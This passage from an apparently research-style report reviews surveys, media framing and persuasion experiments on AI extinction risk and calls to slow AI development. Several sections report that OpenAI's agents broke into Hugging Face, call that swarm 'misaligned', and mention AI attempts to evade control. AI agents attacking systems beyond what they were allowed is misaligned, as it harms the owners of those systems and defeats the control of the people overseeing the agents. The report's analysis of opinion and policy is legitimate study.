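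The most relevant Chinese evidence is the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, which reports an April 2024 survey of 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University. Of these students, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society. The students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of the listed causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Optimism may not explain that ranking, because Britons are far more pessimistic about AI and also ranked it below nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

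In the version of *Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum, 85% of the students thought the government should regulate AI and 6% thought it should not. That is as high as the share of Britons who wanted stronger laws, although 69% of Britons in *UK Compass* were concerned about AI's future. Because optimists also want rules, support for regulation is a poor measure of how much people fear losing control of AI.

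*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compared Chinese and German views of many possible AI developments. Chinese participants gave AI surpassing human intelligence a risk score of 40%, the same as AI supervising people's private lives. They considered AI conversation partners for the elderly fairly safe. Misuse by criminals scored highest, at 100%, because everyone who answered chose the maximum. Such agreement would be surprising in a large group, so only a few people may have rated each statement. The 40% score may also not reflect concern about losing control of AI, since AI could surpass human intelligence and remain under human control.

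Translation adds a further difficulty. The usual Chinese term for existential risk is *shengcun fengxian*, according to SOAS China Institute's *Existential Risk* (2025). It means roughly "survival risk", which respondents could take to mean a risk to the survival of a person or a business rather than of humanity. The institute also questions how far the Chinese state would share a gloomy view of such dangers with the public. If people seldom hear officials or the media discuss the end of humanity, low concern may mean that they don't know the argument rather than that they have rejected it. Some may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes.

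Students at China's two most prestigious universities are also a very unusual group, and their answers are more than two years old. Searches found no survey of the general Chinese public about extinction or loss of control from AI, and none in China about a pause. On a question relevant to an international slowdown, about six in ten of the students thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, while about a quarter thought it would be developed safely either way.

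## How the press and the participants frame the debate

Within two days of Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, coverage had variously presented his essay as a safety warning, a business scheme and a gift to China. Such frames are choices about which aspect of an issue to stress and in what words. Conservative outlets alone used several. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026), in *The American Conservative*, gave Amodei's reasons and added no rebuttal. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presented the AI companies as insincere and sided with Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology.

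### Loss of control and harms already present

Some company heads, many AI scientists and politicians such as Bernie Sanders fear that AI could escape human control, and argue that safety work has to come before much stronger systems. Amodei cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as an example. Day quotes him warning that a more capable swarm with "a similar level of *misalignment*" could have caused a catastrophe. The warning's weak point is its assumption that more capable agents would be as misaligned as these were. Developers might fix the problem first, or the agents might become better at hiding it.

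Opponents reply that the fear is exaggerated. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the risks overblown, and Sacks said, "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

AI ethics researchers raised a different objection in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's letter had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models, to support its case. Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on the paper published a rebuttal. They argued that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and overlooked what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking other people's data, mass-producing synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and label machine-made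 content.

The researchers object partly because lawmakers who focus on extinction have less time for problems such as biased hiring software. They also object that the focus on extinction shifts blame, since a company can present itself as humanity's protector against the escape of a machine it built, but is the culprit when it underpays the people who label its data. The researchers also thought that talk of all-powerful AI advertised the companies' products.

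The letter's defenders could answer that it raised propaganda and jobs before loss of control, and that a six-month halt would have cost the leading labs money. The charge of serving the companies fits the one-sentence extinction statement better, because the heads of those labs signed it and it required nothing of them. Some policies would serve both camps, such as outside testing, which can check for both racial bias and attempts to evade control.

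Part of this disagreement is about what researchers should study. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a philosophy thesis, contrasts tests that treat an AI model as an isolated predictor with an approach that studies the model together with its users and institutions. This choice tends to affect whether someone asks what the model might do by itself or who uses it on whom.

### The race with China

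Sacks argued in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China in AI and could lose that lead through too much regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Trump made a similar argument the day after Amodei's essay appeared, saying he wanted to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He conceded that some regulation might be necessary but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also wanted some guardrails, as long as the country kept its edge.

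The more American companies slow down, the faster they would lose their lead over China. If that lead is six months and China keeps its present pace, a complete American halt would use it up in six months. If American companies instead worked at 80% of their present speed, the lead would shrink by a fifth of a month every month and last two and a half years. This calculation ignores the possibility that Chinese labs learn from American ones and would slow down too. Amodei reasoned similarly when he wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

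Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, thought that treating China as an existential adversary made cooperation harder (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). If he is right, describing AI development as a race helps make it one, because a government that expects its rival to refuse a deal has less reason to propose one.

Trump wrote on 14 September that China was the only one happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. On the same day, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China was calling the proposal a "Cold War tactic". So each side suspected a slowdown would help the other. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) reported that both Europe and China were calling for guardrails, which suggests that China did not oppose all limits.

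### Hype and regulatory capture

Critics who question AI companies' motives often accuse them of both hype and regulatory capture. The hype accusation is that a company calling its product dangerous is also telling investors how powerful it is. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, usually to the disadvantage of smaller competitors.

Critics who doubted the motives behind calls for a pause and for regulation had evidence in 2023. Elon Musk signed the letter asking for a pause the same month he registered a new AI company. Sam Altman asked the US Senate that May for an agency to license the most capable models, and Time reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union for weaker rules. These facts suggest that the companies preferred rules they had helped to design, but they don't show that the danger is unreal.

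In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House "AI and crypto czar", accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he responded to the calls of September 2026 by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier and could agree not to build superintelligence. But he said they should stop asking for two things in return. One was an exemption from antitrust law, the rules against competitors acting together, "so you can form a cartel". The other was a government approval process that would replace product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. He also questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) used the cartel line as its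 summary.

A few days later, Sacks went further and suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation, which had set off the latest round of warnings, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Coxon had accused the companies of gambling with people's lives, which makes it seem less likely that they arranged his resignation.

Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and made an argument that is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. In ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thought the companies wanted rules because they would profit from them, but Trump thought the rules would ruin the companies. Both could be partly right about different rules. A limit on how fast companies can develop frontier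 AI would hurt the leaders most and give everyone else time to catch up. An expensive approval process would hurt small companies more, since a large one can spread the cost over more customers.

Aidan Gomez, head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, complained that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would set the standards and decide how fast the technology could advance. He has a commercial interest too, but even companies that sincerely want to prevent a disaster could write rules that suit themselves. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing and outside evaluators, but also wanted academics and other countries to have a say, ABC News reported.

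Supporters of an antitrust exemption usually argue that a company that slows down alone will lose customers and staff to its competitors, while an agreement between them to slow down may be illegal. Altman weakened this argument when he said, according to Huamani and Chan, that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. OpenAI also followed Anthropic in promising to give outside evaluators access. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution noted that such audits would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until the companies published firm commitments. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the international cooperation needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic". She suggested holding companies responsible for the risks and limiting their data centres' access to electricity and water.

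Product liability, which Sacks preferred, has the advantage of not requiring official approval. Mark Zuckerberg similarly argued that the threat of "significant liability" already gives companies a reason to be careful. Liability works well for harms that leave victims who can sue and a company that can pay them, but it is a poor deterrent against extinction, which would leave neither. Sacks's argument is therefore most convincing to people who already reject the loss-of-control frame.

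His opponents have questioned his motives in turn. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), published by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project two months before the dispute, described Sacks as an investor with extensive AI holdings who was steering policy to the industry's benefit. Nearly everyone with influence in this debate stands to gain from some outcome, so accusations about motives seldom settle it. It is more useful to ask who would write a proposed rule, who could check it and whom it would bind.

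### Jobs and children

Barack Obama advised Democrats in September 2026 to campaign on AI in "very concrete ways". He suggested that they present plans for safety and for keeping the technology from corrupting children, and that they say where jobs would disappear, ABC News reported. This frame treats AI as a threat to ordinary family life, which suits politicians because voters can picture a laid-off cousin or a child who talks to a chatbot all night more easily than a swarm of AI agents.

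Calls for retraining and age limits partly overlap with the concerns of the ethics researchers of 2023, because both address harms that AI can cause without escaping human control. Some opponents reply that AI will create jobs and growth. People who fear loss of control object that these measures would not stop a superintelligence. The two frames can be combined, as Obama did when he put safety first on his list.

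### "Doomers", "accelerationists" and people in between

"Doomer" is mostly used by people who think the fear of extinction is exaggerated to describe those who take it seriously. In August 2025, for example, Sacks wrote that the doomers' predictions had been wrong. Some AI researchers jokingly call themselves doomers, and ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to a catastrophe. The word is misleading because it suggests people who have given up, whereas most people called doomers campaign for laws or work on making AI safe.

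"Accelerationist" began as a label people chose for themselves. Around 2022, a group on Twitter started calling its outlook "effective accelerationism", a play on effective altruism, and members added "e/acc" to their profiles. They hold that faster technological progress is good in itself and that attempts to restrain it do more harm than the technology does. They call their opponents "decels" as an insult. Critics have since come to use "accelerationist" for almost anyone who opposes regulation.

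The September dispute shows how poorly the two labels describe the participants. Huang wanted no new laws but said that each company should pace itself until it was confident in its product. Critics might call Amodei a doomer, but he runs a frontier AI company. Huamani and Chan reported that his September essay listed a pause as one of the agreements governments could sign, but the hardest to achieve. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, also wanted to develop advanced AI safely but thought that Anthropic made the risks worse by treating its model Claude as if it were a person.

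Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject the choice between two camps in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is much slower. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will end in superintelligence, partly because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

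Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should reform institutions and make society more resilient to attacks and accidents. They had already criticised the pause letter in 2023 for neglecting existing harms, but they do not favour leaving things as they are. People who expect superintelligence soon will object that institutions reform slowly and that no amount of resilience would help against an opponent that can outthink the defenders. But better-protected hospitals and power grids would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives.

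### How much coverage each frame gets

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the most detailed recent count of AI risks in the news, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They searched a global news database for English-language articles from outlets in six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. After removing press-release sites and similar sources, they had 178,172 links, but because of paywalls and dead pages they could retrieve the text of only 31,252 articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 12,385 of these as describing at least one negative effect of AI. It summarised 36,793 such effects, about three per article, and sorted them into seven categories from a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT.

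| Share of articles on AI's harms that mention | US | UK | US left-leaning | US right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37% | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Malicious use | 31% | 38% | 36% | 43% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | 21% | 25% | 36% |
| Safety failures and limitations | 20% | – | – | – |
| Misinformation | 20% | 18% | 22% | 21% |

An article can fall into several categories, so the columns do not add up to 100%. The first category includes jobs, inequality, culture and the environment. Loss of control falls mainly under "safety failures and limitations", but that category also includes chatbots whose crude safeguards break easily. The 20% for the United States is therefore closer to an upper limit on coverage of loss of control than to an estimate of it.

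Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets also covered different problems within the same category. Under discrimination, left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, while right-leaning ones complained of chatbots biased against conservatives. Under safety failures, left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI that could annihilate humanity. Allaham and colleagues did not count how often such stories appeared, and the right-leaning group contained only about 460 articles. Still, these examples suggest that fear of extinction was not a left-wing theme in the American press before Trump called it a hoax.

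GPT-4o agreed well with the researchers. On 300 effects that they sorted by hand, the model scored 0.90 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed items and false ones. It scored 1.00 on safety failures, but that score is less reliable than it looks because the seven categories averaged only about 43 test cases each. The missing articles are a bigger weakness, because paywalled newspapers may cover AI differently from free sites.

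*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) ranked six kinds of risk by how often news media around the world reported them. Societal risks came first, followed by risks to legal rights, cognitive risks and unsafe content. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks, but ranked fourth in Europe. The study describes existential risks as a small but not negligible part of the coverage.

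That ranking is evidence against the strongest version of the ethics researchers' fear, that talk of extinction would crowd everything else out of the news. It doesn't show whether existing harms would have received even more coverage without the letters.

There is little evidence on how coverage has changed over time. Allaham and colleagues combined 34 months of articles, so their totals do not show whether attention to loss of control rose after the 2023 letters. They cite earlier studies that found a sharp increase in news about AI overall, so the number of articles on extinction could have grown even if their share stayed the same. They also note that a 2018 study of the British press found that right-leaning papers stressed economics and geopolitics and left-leaning papers stressed bias and privacy, whereas a later study of headlines found no strong divide. Both 2025 studies were published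 too early to cover the superintelligence statement or anything that happened in 2026.

Counts like these measure what outlets publish, so an article that ten people open counts as much as one that ten million read. They also don't distinguish between outlets' attitudes. A report on Trump's "hoax" posts and an editorial in favour of a ban would both count as coverage of extinction, though one might calm readers and the other alarm them. The counts also don't show whether coverage influences readers or readers influence coverage, because editors also choose stories they expect readers to want.

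## Experiments on what changes people's minds

An experiment can show whether an article about extinction makes people more worried, because the researchers decide at random who reads it. A poll that finds more worry among readers can't show this, since they may have been worried already. Suppose 600 people are randomly assigned to read the article and another 600 to read one about gardening. Afterward, 46% of the first group and 40% of the second support a pause. Apart from chance differences, the groups were alike before they read anything, so the six-point gap must be due to the article or to chance. The gap's standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 600 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 600), or about 2.9 points. If the article had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large in about 4 of 100 such experiments.

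Many studies of messages about AI have no comparison group. The researchers question people, show them a message and question them again. This costs less, but participants can often guess which answer the researchers hope for, and some answer differently the second time even if nothing has persuaded them. Asking people how much their own minds have changed is weaker still. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson reported that 52% of readers said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, but some may have said so out of politeness.

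### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The most careful experiments tested the ethics researchers' fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies of 10,800 people in total, recruited through Prolific between February and June 2024. All were in the United States except 1,500 Britons in the second study. Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

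In the first study, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. Figures in bold remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

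| Rating and scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| The same, 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| The same, 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

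The allowance matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of 69 tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Only the fall of 0.42 points in May supports the ethics researchers' fear. It was just short of statistical significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the larger June study. The published June figures imply a standard error of about 0.15 points for that rating, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. People in every group also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

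The headlines clearly made AI seem more dangerous, but the strongest evidence for this comes from an ambiguous question. People had to say how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, and a person can think AI is capable of something without expecting it to happen. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. A survey respondent can worry about one thing without worrying less about another, but a parliament has limited time and a foundation has limited money. The ethics researchers were at least as worried about lawmakers as about newspaper readers, so the experiments don't answer their main objection.

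### Jobs and children compared with extinction

Campaigners who argue that talk of extinction doesn't work often cite a different study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They drew respondents from five online panels and weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which had stressed personal worries about AI in its own survey a few months earlier.

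The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The messages were similar in length but varied in approach. Some stated a risk, some appealed to consensus and others told a story. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four random messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving everything a high score.

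Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, and the theme of children also scored well. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Inequality, mental health and existential risk more often came out as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average. Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

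Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18), so chance is unlikely to explain large differences between messages. But each theme had only three messages, a small sample of what a campaigner could say about it. Without one message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, the mental health theme's average rose to zero, the midpoint of the scale. A badly worded message could have lowered the extinction theme's average in the same way. The messages were written before the summer of 2026, so none could mention the hack of Hugging Face.

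The method ranks messages on six themes against one another, so a theme's rank doesn't show whether its messages would move people to act. The study had no control group that saw no message, and the researchers did not count petitions signed or letters sent. It is therefore evidence that Americans in October 2025 found messages about jobs and children more compelling than messages about extinction, but it doesn't show that messages about jobs mobilise people or that messages about extinction fail to.

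The same paper contains evidence against the claim about jobs. In focus groups, people cared deeply about employment but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. An average can also hide a committed minority. If a message about extinction did not move 95% of people but turned 5% into regular volunteers, it would rank badly but still be very useful to a movement.

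Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers to explain the low score. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, they defend themselves against reminders of it by dismissing the message or clinging to what they already believe. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI quickly improves itself feels unrealistic. The third is the self-reference effect, which means that people tend to remember and engage with information better when it connects to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a child growing too attached to a chatbot, but has no experience that resembles an AI takeover.

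These explanations are plausible, but the researchers took them from work on other subjects and acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly on AI risk. Avoidance of mortality fits the other evidence poorly, because Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated AI as more dangerous after reading the headlines about catastrophe. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, also fits it poorly, since Trippenbach and colleagues themselves count it among the films that mobilised the public. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. This supports the third barrier, but also suggests that people can face the subject of mass death when they have a real event to picture.

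They also compared Google searches for "AI extinction" and "AI regulation". Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023 but stayed low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. That news would probably have raised searches whatever campaigners had been saying, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of their messages.

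*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), an experiment registered for that June, has a better design for testing messages about jobs. Bottan and Preuss planned to show each of 1,500 people a video about how technology replaces workers, how it makes workers more productive, or an unrelated idea from economics, and then to measure support for regulating AI. The registry entry contains no results.

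### News items and short arguments

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory showed each of seven real news items to about 50 Americans. It asked them its usual open question about causes of extinction before and after they saw the item. Depending on the item, about 30% to 52% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up. The Economist's item did best and two from Fox News did worst. Average concern about AI rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on an eleven-point scale.

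Only 12% of participants named AI before reading about it causing extinction, and about half did a few minutes afterwards. These results are less impressive than they look, because participants could repeat what they had just read. It is more surprising that the other half did not name AI.

The Existential Risk Observatory also asked whether AI labs should adopt the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. The share answering "yes" rose from 24% to 39%, and the share answering "yes" or "maybe" from 61% to 73%. Support for a government moratorium if the labs did not act rose from 22% to 35%. Both "yes" figures are far below those in most polls of the time, probably because participants could choose "maybe". Support fell after one of the two Fox News items.

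The observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with under 60% for Fox News. That may be true, but the items also differed in length, arguments and speakers. The gap between the best and worst items, 52% and 30%, is about 2.3 standard errors with 50 people per item, which is not very surprising given 21 possible pairs to compare. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum added that Prolific's volunteers are more liberal and educated than the public. Fox News might have come first among conservatives.

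The research group AI Impacts found much smaller effects in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. For the ten real arguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from a starting average of 24%. Across all eleven, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. People who used a slider both raised and lowered their estimates more often, presumably because they could not return the slider to exactly where they had first set it.

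In an earlier trial of 40 people, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many participants lowered their estimate as raised it. Campaigners therefore can't assume that an effect measured without counterarguments would persist in a public debate.

The eleventh argument, a control, claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the three worst at raising estimates, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. The survey was small and informal, with about 45 people per argument, but the mismatch suggests that studies like Trippenbach and colleagues', which rely on what people find compelling, may not show which arguments change people's minds.

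### Audiences that had already heard the message

Kestin and Soares studied a longer form of persuasion at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spent 13 minutes presenting the case that advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

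The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, a jump that looks big only because people chose from wide ranges, which the researchers represented by their midpoints. The question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the estimates in both surveys.

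| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers probably moved most because they had heard the fewest arguments before. Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts' decline may have occurred because experts were better placed to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing understands human values better. But the decline comes from only two people, so chance is just as good an explanation.

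The attendees had all chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the surveys were anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early, the results exaggerate its effect.

Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. Kestin and Soares compare this with two other surveys that used the same statement: 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed in July 2023, and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. They suggest that agreement may have grown as AI improved, but the 53-point gap between this audience and the undergraduates more likely reflects who comes to such an event. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates.

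Rethink Priorities put the same sentence to 2,407 US adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after its release, and estimated that 59% of the public agreed and 26% disagreed. Adults under 25 were the most likely to disagree, which fits the undergraduates' low figure. Even so, this public warning by the heads of the leading AI companies had hardly changed how much people worried about AI in daily life, perhaps because many never heard it. An estimated 68% worried only a little or not at all, compared with 71% in April. A randomly chosen American in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one chosen in April, where 50% would mean no change.

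### Who delivers the warning

Liberals found AI company heads' warnings of catastrophe fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Engagious held separate groups for liberal and conservative men and women. In late July 2026, its script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei.

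For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. Participants mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because the new script compared AI risk to science fiction.

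Engagious changed several parts of the script at once and tested it on different people, so it can't be sure that the incident made the difference. Still, AI Impacts had also found that an appeal to expert opinion did worst of the arguments it tested. A reader of that survey plausibly suggested that the experts may have reassured participants, because the text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, and participants had started from an average of 24%.

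Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked US voters whether they agreed with quotations from well-known people, without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment, 44% with Senator Josh Hawley's attack on AI as a threat to working people, and 32% with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's view that developing AI is a moral obligation. Because the names were hidden, the results show which statements people liked, but not whether they would trust a pope more than a senator. To test that, researchers would have to attribute the same words to different speakers at random.

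The same survey, for the Institute for Family Studies, did include a randomised test. Voters learned that a Democratic or Republican candidate held one of three positions on AI, then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Support for making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Toscano and Stone did not test a position on extinction or a pause. However, people evidently take a loss of control seriously when the example is concrete. If a company's AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, 69% of voters supported heavy penalties, almost the same as the 70% who supported them if an AI talked a depressed teenager into suicide.

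It is unclear whether long conversations about AI risk would persuade people better than short messages. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research on other political topics in which long exchanges with a chatbot were no more persuasive than one basic argument. Searches found no randomised test of whether a book or film about AI risk changes people's minds.

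Campaigners have turned to online video. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration with another creator received 1.6 million. These figures don't show how many viewers changed their minds, since they may include people who were already convinced or who stopped watching after ten seconds.

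None of these studies surveyed people again weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory surveyed people immediately after the news items, and Kestin and Soares did so on the same evening as the talk. Searches found no measurement of how long the effect of any message about AI extinction lasts.

### Whether to speak plainly about extinction

Those who favour speaking plainly want more people to know the actual argument. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* claims that higher awareness makes regulation significantly more likely, and that people who know about the risk often support a government-mandated pause. Part of the link between awareness and support may run the other way, since people already wary of AI may pay more attention to warnings.

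Trippenbach and colleagues would start with AI's effects on jobs, children and relationships. They expect pressure over these problems to produce safety testing, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, which would also help against catastrophes. Their model is environmental policy, where separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy eventually grew into a single agenda. They admit this might not happen with AI, because lawmakers could pass an age limit for chatbots and do nothing more.

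Engagious recommends discussing both present and future risks, starting with present harms, then the Hugging Face incident, then future catastrophe and finally specific rules. It had expected that discussing present harms would earn enough trust to make catastrophe believable, but found that listeners also needed a real example. Gilardi likewise said in a University of Zurich announcement that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

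Which risks a campaign should emphasize depends partly on the policy it supports. Engagious' participants supported rules such as mandatory incident reports and an emergency off switch whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those rules may not need to mention extinction. A ban on superintelligence is harder to justify by present harms, because people who want protection from today's chatbots could get it without a ban. Campaigners who mainly fear extinction but talk only about jobs also risk losing credibility if their audience finds out.

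An experiment could settle much of this dispute by randomly assigning people to a plain message about extinction, a message about jobs, Engagious' sequence or an unrelated text, then offering everyone a real petition to sign and contacting them again a month later. If 3% signed after the unrelated text, researchers would need about 1,500 people per group, or 6,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5%. Hoes and Gilardi's June study was not much smaller, with 4,800 people.

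## Surveys of officials, security professionals and AI researchers

Lawmakers, officials, security professionals, company leaders and AI researchers have far more influence over AI policy than ordinary voters. They are also much harder to survey. Online panels contain few of them, so researchers usually must contact them individually, and most ignore the request.

### Why elites are hard to survey

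Congress has 535 voting members. If a tenth of them answered a questionnaire, the pollster would have about 54 responses and a margin of error of roughly 13 points, even if the respondents were a random sample. In practice, assistants screen the requests and may fill in the form themselves. Members may also fear that frank answers will leak, since party, state and committee can be enough to identify a member.

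People who already care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 officials worry about AI, and 20% of them reply to a survey, compared with 10% of the others. The respondents would be 60 worried officials and 70 others, so the survey would show 46% of officials worried when the true figure is 30%. Weighting by age or party would correct little of this error.

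Some studies deliberately select people for their interest in the subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give their judgments over several rounds. Of its 272 experts, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, but only nine worked for a frontier AI company and 12 for a government. Such a group is well suited to ranking risks, but its answers can't show how many experts in general have heard of these risks.

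Kestin and Soares note that before the Harvard talk, the audience's median estimate of the risk was about ten times the median among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. They attribute the gap partly to the audience's self-selection, and partly to changes in the wording and more than two years of AI progress.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials, drew random samples, so the researchers did not rely on their own contacts. It obtained 524 complete responses in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 a year later, after it. Officials could decline to take part, and those interested in AI may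 have replied more often.

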